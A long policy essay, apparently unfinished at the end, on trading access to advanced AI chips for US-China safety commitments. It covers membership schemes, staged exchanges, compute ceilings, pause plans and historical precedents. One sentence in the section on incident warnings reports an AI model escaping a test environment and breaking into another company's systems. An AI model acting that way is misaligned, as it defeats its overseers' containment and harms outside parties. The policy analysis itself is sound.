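Access to advanced chips could give states a reason to make safety commitments, since American and allied companies make nearly all of the best chips and China wants more than it can get. Some proposals would reserve chips for states that join a safety agreement. Others would ease existing controls on China as part of a deal, or keep them to strengthen the American position.

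### Chips for members only

Belfield (2024), in *Domestic frontier AI regulation, an IAEA for AI, an NPT for AI*, proposes a Secure Chips Agreement. An international agency would set standards for regulating the largest training runs and check whether each state enforces them. Members would sell large quantities of the best chips only to states that pass, and a state that fails could qualify later. Belfield would build the agreement in four phases:

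1. Chip makers and large buyers report every transfer to a registry, which could start with six companies.
2. Auditors make random checks, and the last recorded holder answers for any chip that goes missing.
3. Manufacturers add security features to the chips, such as proof of location.
4. Members withhold the best chips from states outside the agency.

Washington could carry out the first three phases simply to enforce its own controls, so it need not decide on the fourth for years.

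Under O'Keefe's (2024) proposal in *Chips for Peace*, rich members would regulate their own developers and keep dangerous capabilities from non-members, as in Belfield's scheme, but they would also share the benefits of AI with poorer members, for example through subsidised models, computing capacity or cash. This sharing would compensate states for the cost of regulation and give them a reason to prefer the agreement to technological aid from China.

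Trager, Harack and colleagues (2023) propose in *International Governance of Civilian AI* that an international organisation certify governments rather than companies. A certified government would license large models, their developers and large data centres. In their illustration, licensing starts at 10²⁴ operations for a model and about 1,000 advanced chips for a data centre. A data centre with 1,000 H100s could reach the model threshold in about a month. Certified states would refuse to import AI products from uncertified states or to sell them chips.

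| | Secure Chips Agreement | Chips for Peace | Certification of governments |
|---|---|---|---|
| Obligations | Regulate large training runs, track advanced chips | Regulate developers, share benefits, keep dangerous capabilities from non-members | License models, developers and data centres |
| Benefits | Large purchases of the best chips | Chips and software, with extra help for poorer members | Chips, export markets, help with monitoring |
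| Judge | An international AI agency | Central inspectors and other members | An international AI organisation |
| Penalty | No new advanced chips until the state complies | Expulsion and loss of chips and software | Loss of chips and export markets |

Aviation already works roughly as Trager and colleagues propose. A UN agency audits how well each country supervises its airlines but doesn't impose penalties itself. American regulators can ban the airlines of a country that falls short.

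Punishing a state usually takes political effort that each member of an agreement would rather leave to the others. Trager and colleagues suggest certifying only states that restrict trade with uncertified ones. Each member would then have the penalty in its own law, and members would have to act together to avoid applying it. Trager and colleagues also cite a study that found treaties tied to trade or finance are the most likely to achieve their aims. The weakness is that if one very large market left, others might follow.

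The import ban could hurt China far more than losing its modest foreign AI revenue would. It would cover goods whose supply chains include uncertified AI, and these might soon make up much of China's factory exports. But a penalty that large could start a trade war, so importing countries might hesitate to use it.

China is much less certain to get chips in return for safety commitments. Trager and colleagues expect certification to be necessary for buying chips but not sufficient, because the present controls have other purposes. Their scheme also covers only civilian AI, while the declared aim of the American controls is to slow China's military modernisation. Unless members promise to sell to any certified state, a membership scheme gives China a weaker incentive than it gives a friendly country.

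### How far the nuclear comparison holds

Belfield and O'Keefe both draw on the Non-Proliferation Treaty of 1968. Under the treaty, states without nuclear weapons promise not to acquire them and accept inspections by the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA). In return, they get access to peaceful nuclear technology, and the five recognised nuclear powers promise to pursue disarmament. Article III allows exports of nuclear material and equipment only to states that accept these inspections, and Belfield would apply the same rule to chips.

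The supply of chips is in some ways easier to control than the supply of nuclear goods. According to Belfield, each item on the list of the Nuclear Suppliers Group, the club of exporting countries, has 6 to 59 manufacturers, while many steps in the chip supply chain have one to three.

Acceptable and unacceptable uses are harder to separate for chips than for uranium. Reactor fuel is typically enriched to below 5 per cent and weapons-grade uranium to about 90 per cent, so an inspector can tell them apart by measuring enrichment. No measurement of a chip shows whether its owner will train a medical model or one that can design a pathogen. Jack Goldsmith, a law professor at Harvard, raised this objection with the journalist Sebastian Mallaby, who recounts it in an interview with The Wire China. A treaty would have to define the unacceptable uses of a technology that also has many acceptable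 ones.

A larger difficulty is that the nuclear powers shared an interest in stopping everyone else from getting the bomb, as Trager and colleagues point out, and the nuclear treaty was not a bargain between rivals over their own arsenals. The treaty recognises China as one of five nuclear powers, but an American-led chip agreement would require China to qualify for access. Belfield acknowledges that critics could call this arrangement unfair and that it might antagonise China, and he thinks an agency of American allies without China is more likely. The treaty is therefore a better guide to what Washington and Beijing might jointly ask of other countries than to a deal between the two.

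O'Keefe leaves open whether China should join, but warns that his scheme would be much weaker without China if China built an independent chip industry. Nuclear history also suggests that the scheme would be slow to set up, since IAEA members did not agree on a standard form of inspection until about thirteen years after the agency was founded.

### Easing the controls as part of a deal

Mallaby, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, supported the existing chip export controls in print in January 2023. He changed his mind in 2026 after eight days in China, where people kept raising AI safety without being asked. He told The Wire China that he wouldn't give up the controls unilaterally, but that loosening them to get a safety agreement would be "a trade worth considering".

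In the agreement he has in mind, both governments would review powerful models before release, as the US Food and Drug Administration reviews medicines, and neither would allow dangerous ones to be published with open weights. He thinks other countries would have to go along because none of them has an independent supply of AI technology.

Mallaby admits that about 30 conversations on a book tour are thin evidence of what Beijing would sign. His translator warned him that safety was a subject for an elite and that the Communist Party mainly wanted to go faster. But the proposal doesn't depend on Chinese leaders sharing American fears. Mallaby expects them to restrict domestic use of models with strong hacking abilities for their own reasons. An offer of chips could persuade them to also stop Chinese developers from publishing such models for use abroad, which they might not do unprompted.

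His case is in some tension with his claim that the controls achieve little, since Chinese developers are only about six months behind. If so, the United States gives up little by easing them, but China may not gain much either. The trade makes sense only if relief is worth more to China than the United States loses by granting it. That is possible, because relief has commercial as well as strategic value. In the earlier budget example, a developer freed from the controls gains only about two months of progress, but it also gets about 50% more compute for the same money and no longer has to plan for a sudden cut-off.

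Chris McGuire, who worked on chip controls in the Biden White House, disagrees about how much the United States would lose by offering China chips. According to Mallaby, McGuire thinks the chip shortage will hurt China more as AI needs more compute, especially if American companies restrict access to their best models and make distillation harder. If he is right, the United States would give up an advantage that was about to grow.

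A smaller exchange of this kind has already taken place with a friendlier country. Winter-Levy (2024) recounts in *The AI Export Dilemma* that G42, an AI company in the United Arab Emirates, reportedly sold its stakes in Chinese firms and removed its Huawei equipment while seeking American technology through a partnership with Microsoft. The deal also reportedly included security rules. Winter-Levy lists other conditions Washington could attach to chips, such as reporting AI incidents, checking data-centre customers and protecting model weights. However, G42 had no domestic chip supplier, and its government wasn't competing with the United States for the lead in AI.

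### Keeping the controls as leverage

McGuire, in *How Trump Should Approach AI Talks With China*, agrees that the two countries will eventually have to cooperate, because a terrorist with an AI-designed pathogen would threaten both. But he would keep export controls out of the talks and tighten them at the same time. He estimates that tighter controls could extend the American lead from eight months to 18 or 24. He argues that a Chinese government that far behind would see American AI as a grave threat and welcome an agreement that put even modest limits on it. It would also be more likely to comply, because it would fear that superior American AI would expose any cheating.

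McGuire is thus offering China American restraint but no chips. His strategy would take time, because a lead measured in months can't grow by more than one month per month. Going from eight months to 18 would take ten months if Chinese developers made no progress, and 20 if they advanced at half the American pace. A wider lead also makes American restraint harder to obtain. In Aarne and Petrie's model, a leader that expects to win needs a larger concession before it will sign. In Gan's model, a weaker follower has more to gain by cheating, so McGuire's claim that weakness would make China comply depends mainly on China's fear of detection.

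McGuire argues that Beijing isn't interested in safety for its own sake, citing talks in 2024 to which Washington sent technical experts and Beijing sent diplomats who complained about chip controls. The same episode could support Mallaby, since it suggests that Beijing would accept looser chip controls in exchange for safety commitments.

Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, has a different reason for keeping the controls. In an essay published after DeepSeek's R1 appeared in January 2025, he wrote that their purpose was to keep democratic countries at the forefront of AI. Soon afterwards he told ChinaTalk that he was still concerned about a race, and worried that the United States and China would be evenly matched, with nothing to stop either from racing. Bloomberg's *Anthropic CEO Says Selling Advanced AI Chips to China Is ‘Crazy’* (2026) reports that he called Washington's move to allow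 H200 sales "crazy". He later told Axios, in remarks that Finviz reproduces, that cutting off the chip supply would provide "the time and the buffer" to deal with AI's dangers properly.

His company, Anthropic, makes a similar case. In Senate testimony for the company, Chhabra (2025) called access to chips and chipmaking tools the most important controllable factor in whether China closes the gap. In a policy paper published in May 2026, Anthropic sets out two possible futures for 2028 and urges the United States and its allies to protect their lead in compute. According to the news site Domino Theory, Anthropic argues in the paper that if Chinese models caught up, companies on both sides would rush their releases and both governments would hesitate to regulate. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers, so it has a commercial interest in this position, although that doesn't make the argument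 wrong.

McGuire argues that the controls create pressure for a later agreement. Amodei thinks they also provide time, which would still be useful after an agreement in case China broke it. A government that accepted Amodei's argument about time would have little reason to trade the controls away at any stage. But the extra time helps only if the leading side uses it for safety, and competition among American developers could prevent that.

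Critics reply that pressure makes diplomacy harder. Domino Theory quotes Paul Triolo, a partner at the consultancy DGA Group, who expects Anthropic's approach to make technical discussions of safety harder. The Cairo Review's *A Costly Illusion of Control* claims that the contest over AI has already held back an international safety framework. Mallaby calls the controls an act of aggression and asks Americans to imagine being subject to them. China agreed to a dialogue on AI in May 2026, while most of the controls were still in force, so they haven't prevented talks. It is harder to tell whether they prevent commitments, because an agreement needs both trust and pressure, and increasing one can reduce the other.

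### What the supplier can take back

The US government can't recall a chip once it has been sold, so a buyer could accept safety commitments, take delivery and then abandon the commitments. O'Keefe similarly worries that poorer members of his scheme might leave with shared compute and model weights. He wants benefits that help recipients but are robust to defection, and he doesn't claim to know how to design them.

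Belfield argues that advanced chips are hard to stockpile because new generations quickly make old ones uncompetitive. A state that wants to stay near the frontier therefore has to keep buying. Renting out chips gives the supplier more control than selling them, because a cloud company can close an account within minutes of being told to.

Suppose a state breaks its promise as soon as its chips are running, inspectors take three months to notice, and the supplier takes another month to act. A state that rents the chips gets four months of compute while in breach, whereas one that bought them keeps them for their whole useful life, say four years, which is twelve times as long.

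That comparison leaves out Belfield's point. If the leader's total compute doubles every six months, as Gan assumes, an old chip is worth half as much relative to the leader's total after six months and a quarter as much after a year. With this weighting, the four months of renting are worth 3.2 months of a new chip and the four years of ownership are worth 8.6 months, less than three times as much. Sales are therefore less dangerous than they first appear, as long as the leader's compute keeps growing. If the agreement also limited that growth, old chips would keep their relative value and a cut-off would be a weaker penalty.

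A supplier can end a rental, but the tenant keeps any model it has already trained unless the contract requires the weights to stay in the data centre. The supplier could reduce this risk by at first renting out capacity only for running finished models. Neither method helps after a developer has published dangerous weights, because nobody can retrieve the copies.

The power to cut off a tenant also makes rented compute less attractive to a Chinese developer, especially after Oracle withdrew from its deal with Tencent. An offer of rented compute would have to protect the tenant, such as with a fixed notice period or a list of the violations that justify a cut-off. However, each month of notice would give a cheating tenant another month of compute.

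### How long the offer keeps its value

Relief from export controls is worth less to China as its own chips improve. In the budget example, the restricted developer pays 1.67 for each unit of domestic compute, and removing the controls gives it 33.5 extra units. If the domestic price fell to 1.2, the developer would buy all its compute at home, and relief would add only about 17 units. At a domestic price of 1, relief would add nothing. Winter-Levy notes the argument that Washington should use its leverage before growing Chinese production erodes it, though he is discussing countries that might buy chips from either the United States or China.

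A chip offer's value may rise before it falls, because Huawei's shortage of fast memory could keep its output low for a couple of years. Even so, Beijing would have reason to refuse a permanent commitment in exchange for access it might not need in 2032. Commitments that expire and come up for renewal together with the access would avoid this mismatch.

An offer of chips also loses value if the country receiving it expects the policy to change. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) calls American policy "inconsistent and mercurial", and cites the Trump administration's decisions to drop the AI Diffusion Rule and relax controls on the H200 while Congress was trying to tighten them. The paper focuses on allies and suppliers that can't plan around such changes, but a Chinese government weighing a promise of chips would face the same problem. A treaty would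 bind later presidents more firmly than a licensing rule, but it would need the support of two thirds of the Senate.

Frequent changes to the controls weaken the American bargaining position in another way, because a government that thinks they might loosen next year anyway has little reason to make safety commitments now in exchange for relief. In December 2025, for example, the US government offered China the H200 for a fee, without asking for any safety commitment.

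### An exchange in instalments

Splitting the exchange into small steps solves part of the problem for both sides. Suppose that, to meet a set of commitments, China gives up 6 units of value every half-year by delaying releases, disclosing information and using compute for tests. After inspectors verify each half-year's compliance, the United States grants chip access worth 10 units. If all goes well, China gives up 60 units over five years and receives 100.

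If there is a 20 per cent chance each year that Washington abandons the deal, a single delivery at the end has only a 33 per cent chance of arriving. China would then expect to give up about 38 through its commitments and receive about 33, even if it stopped complying as soon as Washington withdrew, so it would refuse. With instalments, it gives up 6 each time for an expected 8.9, and the most it can lose to a change of policy is 6. An unreliable government can therefore still make a useful offer if it delivers often.

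An exchange with a fixed last instalment can unravel from the end. If China buys the chips outright, it has nothing left to wait for after the tenth delivery, but the commitments still cost it 6 every half-year. Washington also has a reason to withhold the tenth delivery once it has verified the tenth step. If China foresees this, it won't take that step, and the same reasoning then undermines the ninth. Rented capacity avoids this problem because it needs no final delivery, and China can go on comparing a cost of 6 with a benefit of 10 for as long as both sides want the arrangement.

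An invented programme shows how the risks might move between the two sides:

| Stage | China's verified step | American release | Who is most exposed afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Declares the chips in its largest data centres | Sells 50,000 H200s | China, if Washington uses the list to enforce its controls |
| 2 | Lets inspectors confirm the count | Licenses the rental of 100,000 chips abroad for six months | China, whose developers now depend on a foreign licence |
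| 3 | Submits new models to agreed tests before release | Renews the rental and doubles it | United States, if developers keep the models they trained and stop the tests |
| 4 | Complies for two years | Continues the rental and allows regular chip sales | United States, because it can't recall the chips |

Because China always moves first, it also bears the risk during the wait between each step it takes and the release of chips that follows. Faster verification shortens that wait.

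In the first and third stages, the two sides' concessions are meant to be equally reversible. China can't take back a declaration once American officials have read it, so Washington responds with a sale that it can't take back either. The 50,000 chips would add less than 2 per cent to the 2.8 million H100-equivalents that China was estimated to have in April 2026. In the third stage, the tests can stop at any time, and so can the rental. The fourth stage is different because it exchanges chips that last for years for good conduct that could end the next day. Washington could limit that risk by keeping the sales small and relying mostly on the rental.

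The United States tried something similar with North Korea in 1994. North Korea froze its plutonium production under inspection, and an American-led consortium supplied fuel oil every year and began building two power reactors. The consortium would deliver the reactors' key nuclear parts only after North Korea had fully satisfied the inspectors. In late 2002, after Washington accused North Korea of running a secret uranium programme, the consortium stopped the oil. North Korea expelled the inspectors and announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in January 2003. It never received the key parts, so staging the deliveries protected the suppliers. But the reactors were years behind schedule by then, which gave North Korea a complaint too, and inspections of the frozen sites couldn't show what was happening elsewhere. Smuggled or otherwise undeclared chips could cause the same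 problem in a deal over compute.

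## Limits and pauses for parties with unequal compute

An agreement that exchanges chips for commitments still has to settle how much compute each side may use. Negotiators could set the same limit for both sides, cut both by the same proportion, or limit only the size of training runs. When one side starts with several times as much compute as the other, these options distribute the burden very differently.

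### Three ways to set a limit

Suppose the leader has 100 units of compute and the follower has 20. A common ceiling of 20 takes 80 units from the leader and nothing from the follower. Halving both stocks leaves the leader with 50 and the follower with 10. A ceiling of 10 units on any single training run takes no chips from either side, but it bars both from training models as large as before.

The last two columns of the table show how quickly each side could finish a banned run that needs 100 units for one month, or fewer units for proportionally longer.

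| Limit | Leader's stock | Follower's stock | Leader's banned run | Follower's banned run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Common ceiling of 20 | 20 | 20 | 5 months | 5 months |
| Both stocks halved | 50 | 10 | 2 months | 10 months |
| 10 units per training run | 100 | 20 | 1 month | 5 months |

The follower would prefer the common ceiling, under which it would give up only future growth while the leader would have to come down to the follower's level. It would like the halving least, because if safety testing takes a fixed 5 units of compute, it would use half of the follower's remaining stock but only a tenth of the leader's.

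The leader would reject the common ceiling, but its choice between the training ceiling and the halving depends on what it wants. Under the training ceiling, it could do one permitted run and have 90 units left for customers and experiments, while the follower would have 10 left. It could instead do ten permitted runs at once and keep the best model, while the follower could do two. But both sides could train models of the same size. A leader that mainly wants the best model might therefore choose the halving, which would let it train with 50 units while the follower trains with 10.

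Both sides can claim that fairness supports their position. The follower can say that the same rule should apply to everyone, and the leader that everyone should make the same proportional sacrifice. (A Chinese negotiator could also ask for equal compute per person, which would give China about four times the American stock.)

Proportional cuts raise a further problem when export controls have already reduced one side's stock. If the controls have left the follower with 20 units instead of 30, a halving leaves it with 10 instead of 15. A temporary American policy would then have a lasting effect through the treaty. Both sides would also have a reason to buy as many chips as they could before inspectors count them.

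### Equal limits and the response window

Equal limits can also make cheating easier. In Gan's model, equal compute cuts the follower's catch-up time from 12 months to 4.4.

How the two sides become equal matters, though. Under a common ceiling of 100 units, neither side gives up any chips, and the follower could grow from 20 units to 100, creating the equality that shortens the response window. That growth would take about 14 months if the follower's compute doubled every six months, as Gan assumes.

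A common ceiling of 20 would not have that effect. In Gan's equations, the time a follower needs to catch up with a halted leader depends on the follower's own compute, which this ceiling would not change. The window would also stop shrinking during the pause, because neither side could add chips. However, the leader's response would be weaker, because research speed in the model rises with the square root of compute. A leader with 20 units instead of 100 would restart its programme at about 45 per cent of its former speed.

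Halving the follower's compute slows its research by about 29 per cent, which gives the leader more time to respond if the follower cheats. A leader worried about breakout therefore has a serious argument for unequal limits. But the follower also needs time to respond if the leader cheats, and the halving leaves it facing a rival with five times its compute, so it has an equally serious reason to distrust such limits.

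### An agreement to stop large training runs

In *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), Scher, Abecassis and colleagues propose a very low ceiling on training runs. They want to stop anyone from building superintelligence (AI substantially smarter than people at all mental tasks) until researchers know how to make it safe, which they think could take decades.

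The proposed agreement would ban training runs above 10²⁴ operations, about a third of what DeepSeek used for V3. Runs between 10²² and 10²⁴ operations would need written approval from American and Chinese inspectors at the site. Developers could keep using older models that exceed the limit, but could train them for no more than 10²³ further operations.

If training runs were capped at 10²⁴ operations, China's smaller stock of chips would hardly restrict the size of its new models. At the training speed that Scher and colleagues assume, a thousand H100s would perform that many operations in about 12 days. The 2.8 million H100-equivalents that ChinaTalk attributed to China in April 2026 could therefore complete about 7,300 runs of the maximum size every month. The American advantage would lie mostly in older models and in the compute to run them for more customers.

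Inspectors would have to find quite small clusters. Any group of chips more powerful than 16 H100s, which cost about $500,000 in 2025, would have to be in a declared facility within 120 days. Scher and colleagues chose this limit because 16 H100s need about a week to perform 10²² operations but two years for 10²⁴. A secret cluster below the limit could therefore do some unapproved training, but a banned run would take impractically long.

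A ceiling on operations also weakens as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues cite an estimate that the training compute needed for a given level of capability falls threefold each year. At that rate, after three years a run of 10²⁴ operations could match one that needed 2.7 × 10²⁵ at the start. They therefore propose restricting research on better training methods and limiting monitored runs to approved techniques. This would deprive the follower of its usual substitute for chips, since efficient methods have helped Chinese developers stay close to the leaders with less compute.

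The research limits are probably the hardest part to enforce. Inspectors can count chips, but a new algorithm may exist only in a few people's heads. Scher and colleagues would rely on interviews, whistleblowers and intelligence agencies. They think this is feasible because only thousands or tens of thousands of people have the necessary skills.

The proposal would replace much of the present system of export controls. Sales of AI chips between members would have a presumption of approval, although nobody would have to sell. Non-members would face a presumption of denial for chips and chipmaking machines. Members could impose sanctions on countries that tried to build superintelligence, or take stronger action to stop them.

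Chipmaking machines would remain under much tighter control, because every transfer to or within a member state would need the consent of an executive council whose only initial members would be the United States and China. The United States could therefore keep blocking sales of advanced lithography machines to Chinese factories. But China could likewise block machines for American factories, a power no American government has come close to offering it.

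Chinese factories could continue to make AI chips only if inspectors could track the output. The council could also limit each year's production. It decides by consensus, so China could refuse a limit that kept its industry small, and the United States could refuse one that let China catch up. The proposal gives no formula for dividing production, so the council would have to negotiate the ratios.

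Scher and colleagues admit that neither government currently has the political will for such an agreement, and they list the loss of the American technological lead among its drawbacks. They suggest building up to it in stages, starting with transparency and confidence-building measures.

### Plan A

The AI Futures Project's *AI 2040* (2026) recommends, rather than forecasts, a slowdown in which AI keeps advancing. In its scenario, Plan A, the United States and China make a deal in 2029, a year before superintelligence would otherwise have arrived. They stop new training while they set up inspections, then let developers resume under a capability ceiling that both governments raise at the same pace. In 2035 they pause development at roughly the level of the best human experts, and they allow superintelligence only in 2040.

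*Introducing Plan A* (Alexander, 2026) describes inspections in which the two governments would use sales records to find existing chips and move them to data centres open to the other side's auditors. Other auditors would watch the chip factories. Alexander wrote some of the scenario's text, so he isn't an independent reviewer. The project estimates that the inspections would locate 98.5 per cent of existing chips. If China hid the remaining 1.5 per cent of the 2.8 million H100-equivalents in ChinaTalk's figure, it would have about 42,000. The project calculates that a hidden programme of that relative size would need more than a decade to gain a decisive advantage.

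Alexander says the monitoring technology would take one or two years to prepare. Friedman is less optimistic. In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, he points out that the project's own assessment describes core work on physical inspection and large-scale monitoring as not started or not on track.

Daniel Kokotajlo, who co-wrote Plan A, says in 80,000 Hours' *AI 2027's author returns with a plan to change the ending* (2026) that under the plan the United States would give up its lead in algorithms in exchange for a continuing lead in compute. Developers in both countries would publish their training methods but not their models' weights.

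With the earlier stocks of 100 and 20, the leader's effective advantage would be 10 to 1 if its methods produced twice as much from each unit. Publishing those methods under this exchange would reduce the advantage to 5 to 1, and the guaranteed compute lead would stop it from falling further. The guarantee also has a safety purpose, because a follower that knows all the leader's methods could break out from almost the same starting point as the leader, and a shortage of compute would be one of the few things slowing it down.

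Even so, the planned five-year pause is much longer than the 18.9 months an agreement can hold in Gan's main example. Kokotajlo acknowledges that after years of growth, a renewed race could have ten or even a hundred times as much compute behind it.

His team proposes making the growth reversible. The scenario, as quoted in hardlyworking1's *Executive summary*, places China's new data centres in Canada and America's in Mongolia, where the other country could easily seize them. If the deal collapsed, each country would destroy its own chips rather than let the other take them, leaving both with roughly the stocks they had before the deal.

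This threat doesn't affect both sides equally. If the stocks had doubled to 200 and 40, the leader would lose 100 units in a collapse and the follower only 20. *AI 2040: Is it Actually a Deal?*, a critique on the forum LessWrong, argues that China might even gain from mutual destruction if its economy depended less on AI chips. According to the critique, there is also no procedure for settling disputes before they reach that point. In the scenario, when the two governments disagree about a new training method, their presidents bargain and threaten each other until they agree.

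Another objection in the critique is that China may see no need for the deal, because it might expect to catch up. Kokotajlo replies that this would weaken China's reason to sign but strengthen America's, since whichever side is falling behind has more reason to want an agreement. That may be true, but it doesn't show that both sides would ever want an agreement at the same time. His better argument is that both should fear losing control of AI, whoever is ahead. He also says that his team has no strong view about the exact concessions, so the ratio of compute remains open to negotiation.

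Under Plan A, export controls would become a joint licensing system. Chip factories in the United States, Taiwan and China would supply only licensed customers, and both governments would check the deliveries. Alexander presents this as a tighter version of what already exists, but it would be a much larger change for China. Huawei and its manufacturer SMIC could keep producing chips, but American auditors would see their output, and the guaranteed American lead would limit how many of those chips China could add to its own stock. In return for a say over American supply, China would give up much of the independence it wants its domestic chip industry to provide.

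A commenter on the AI Futures Project's announcement prefers heavy restrictions on the supply of compute, and thinks these could delay superintelligence by 15 to 30 years even if algorithms kept improving. Such restrictions would avoid a build-up of chips that somebody might later have to destroy. They would also stop Chinese chip production from growing while China was still far behind, unless they fell mainly on the leading country.

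The project gives Plan A, or something like it, a 5 to 20 per cent chance of happening. Kokotajlo estimates a roughly 15 per cent risk of total catastrophe under the plan, but supports it because he thinks the alternatives are worse.

### The Washington Naval Treaty

Rivals have accepted a fixed, unequal ratio before. The Washington Naval Treaty of 1922 limited the United States and Britain to 525,000 tons of large warships each, Japan to 315,000 tons (60 per cent of the American figure), and France and Italy to 175,000 tons each. Scher and colleagues cite the treaty as a precedent for limits below current levels, because it required the naval powers to scrap dozens of ships.

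Japan's navy had wanted 70 per cent of the American tonnage. Katō Tomosaburō, the navy minister who led the delegation, accepted less because he thought an unlimited race would leave Japan further behind. The United States had a far larger economy and was already building a huge fleet, while Japan's navy took up almost a third of its government's budget. The treaty therefore limited the United States, which could have built the most ships.

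In return, the United States and Britain promised Japan not to build new fortifications in much of the western Pacific, including the Philippines, Guam and Hong Kong. Without stronger bases there, an American fleet would have had to fight far from its repair yards, so a smaller Japanese fleet could still defend its home waters. Japan also kept the new battleship *Mutsu*, which the original American proposal would have scrapped.

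Distance does not protect a party with fewer AI chips in this way, because a model works equally well on the other side of the world. If that party accepted a ratio, it would need a different kind of compensation, perhaps a guaranteed supply of chips or limits on the leader's military uses of AI. Plan A's offer of American algorithms is one attempt at such compensation.

The 1922 naval treaty limited the size of cruisers but not their number, so the competition moved to cruisers. In 1930 the powers agreed on limits for smaller ships as well. Japan got a better overall ratio than in 1922, including equality in submarines, but many Japanese naval officers thought the agreement unsafe and humiliating. A nationalist shot the prime minister who had supported it.

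By 1934 the treaty had lost most of its support in Tokyo. Japan had seized Manchuria and was leaving the League of Nations, and its navy expected to fight the United States one day. The United States had built fewer ships than the treaty allowed but was starting to build more, so Japan's relative strength was about to decline. Japan asked for the same upper limit for all the leading navies. The United States and Britain refused, because equal fleets would have given Japan control of the western Pacific. In December 1934 Japan gave the required two years' notice of withdrawal, and the treaty expired at the end of 1936.

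Leaving didn't solve the problem Katō had seen. In 1940 Congress authorised expanding the US Navy by about 70 per cent, which Japan couldn't match. But an agreement can fail even when the weaker side would do worse without it, if that side's leaders find the ratio intolerable or overestimate their chances in a race. Regular reviews of the ratio might have helped the moderates in Tokyo, although each one would also have given their opponents an opportunity to demand equality.

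The navies also had more time to respond than AI developers would. A battleship took years to build, and rivals could see it in the shipyard. A country that leaves an AI agreement may already own the chips it needs, so two years' notice would be of little use unless the country had to keep to the limits during that time and inspectors could confirm that it did.

### Commitments that don't depend on equal compute

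Some safety commitments need no ratio. Perry World House's *U.S.-China AI Cooperation Under Trump 2.0* notes that even during the Cold War, the United States and the Soviet Union found shared interests in preventing accidental nuclear escalation and limiting the spread of nuclear weapons. The simplest equivalent for AI is a promise to warn the other government about serious incidents. Washington and Beijing have already agreed to set up a channel for such warnings.

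Sending a useful warning takes hardly any compute, so a follower with 20 units could do it as well as a leader with 100. 80,000 Hours recounts how an OpenAI model escaped from a test environment in 2026 and broke into another company's systems through previously unknown software flaws. After a similar incident, either party could report what the system had done, whether it was still running and which software needed repair.

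But even a short notice can help a rival. It shows what the leader's models can do, and a description of an unrepaired flaw is close to instructions for exploiting it. The parties could send the warning at once and withhold the technical details until programmers had fixed the flaw, but in a fast-moving incident the recipient might need those details to protect itself.

Shared test methods would help the follower most. If ready-made methods halved the compute needed for a 5-unit testing programme, the follower would save 12.5 per cent of its 20 units and the leader 2.5 per cent of its 100. However, the follower could use the saved compute to develop more capable models, and the tests may help it do so, since problems that measure whether a model can break into computers can also be used to train a model to hack. The parties might therefore share their procedures and scoring rules but keep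 the most dangerous questions secret.

Joint safety research carries a larger risk of the same kind. Reinforcement learning from human feedback, which uses people's ratings to train a model's behavior, grew partly out of safety research. It also made language models much more useful and helped make ChatGPT a commercial success. Better ways to understand or supervise a model could similarly help developers improve it.

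The United States faced this choice with China in the early 1990s, when China asked for information about the electronic locks that prevent unauthorised use of nuclear weapons. Safer Chinese weapons would have benefited both countries, but the Clinton administration refused because it thought the information would reveal too much about American weapon design.

The possible loss from sharing a single AI method is often much smaller. If effective compute grows thirteenfold a year, a method that makes training 10 per cent more efficient gives a follower that didn't already have it about two weeks of progress. A leader might reasonably accept that loss if the method also made the follower's models much easier to control. Sharing a method that mainly improved performance would be harder to justify, so the two sides would do better to start with research on containing AI systems and detecting sabotage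 than with new training methods.

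## Third countries, chip suppliers and the size of the coalition

The limits and exchanges described so far are mostly between Washington and Beijing, but neither chip controls nor a safety agreement can work without the cooperation of other countries. American controls depend on machines from the Netherlands and Japan and on factories in Taiwan and South Korea. Chinese developers rent many of their best chips in Southeast Asia, and if the two governments limited training runs, a developer could try to move its runs to a country that had made no commitments. Most other governments mainly want good chips and models, and what they will promise in return depends on who else is offering them.

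### Countries that can break a control by selling

When a supplier state copies an American control, its firms lose sales that they could otherwise keep, along with the chance to pick up customers that American firms had to drop. The loss is large for the Netherlands, since China accounted for about 36 per cent of ASML's sales in 2024, according to the company's annual report.

When allies impose export controls at different times, China can keep buying from those that have not yet acted. In October 2022, American makers of chipmaking equipment had to stop many sales to China immediately, but Japan's controls took effect only in July 2023 and the Dutch ones that September. China's share of machine sales by the Dutch company ASML rose from 8 per cent in the first quarter of 2023 to 46 per cent in the third. Part of the rise came from a backlog of earlier orders, but factories can use those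 machines for many years too.

Taiwan has less to gain from selling chips to China. TSMC earned about 70 per cent of its 2024 revenue from North American customers and 11 per cent from Chinese ones, and Taiwan relies on American support for its defence. South Korea is more exposed, because Samsung and SK Hynix run large memory factories in China and need American permission to equip them.

The United States can apply its rules to many foreign machines that contain American technology, so third-country governments aren't entirely free to set their own policies. But China can punish them for complying. Okun and Viterale, in *New US chip rules put pressure on Southeast Asian companies*, recall that South Korean companies suffered after their government installed an American missile-defence system, as did Australian companies after their government questioned the origins of COVID-19.

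### What happened in CoCom

The Western allies had similar disputes for decades in CoCom, the Coordinating Committee for Multilateral Export Controls, through which they restricted technology exports to the Soviet bloc from 1950 to 1994. The members agreed on lists of goods without a treaty, and each member enforced the lists through its own laws. Any member could block an exception.

Members of CoCom, the Western export control committee during the Cold War, disagreed most when controls cost some of them more than others. In 1952, during the Korean War, they adopted stricter limits for China than for the Soviet Union. Britain wanted the trade and dropped the extra limits in 1957, and most of the others followed, though the United States kept its embargo. In 1982 the Reagan administration tried to stop European companies from supplying a Soviet gas pipeline with equipment based on American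 technology. Its case was weakened by the grain that American farmers were still selling to Moscow. Britain, France, West Germany and Italy told their companies to honour the contracts, and the administration dropped the restrictions that November.

Under a 1951 law, the United States threatened to end aid to countries that shipped embargoed goods to the Soviet bloc, but presidents routinely made exceptions for allies to avoid weakening them.

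The best-known leak also came from inside the group. In the early 1980s, Toshiba Machine of Japan and Kongsberg of Norway secretly sold machine tools and controllers for shaping submarine propellers to a Leningrad shipyard. American officials blamed the sale for quieter Soviet submarines, although the submarines had begun to get quieter before the machines arrived. A handful of machine tools can do lasting harm, but a few smuggled chips matter less because training a leading model takes thousands. Chipmaking machines are closer to the Toshiba case, since a handful of them can also do lasting harm.

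CoCom survived these quarrels because its members feared the Soviet Union and most of them relied on American protection. Today's allies agree much less about China, and they have no comparable committee. CoCom's successor, the Wassenaar Arrangement, includes Russia and leaves licensing decisions to national governments.

### Countries that host data centres

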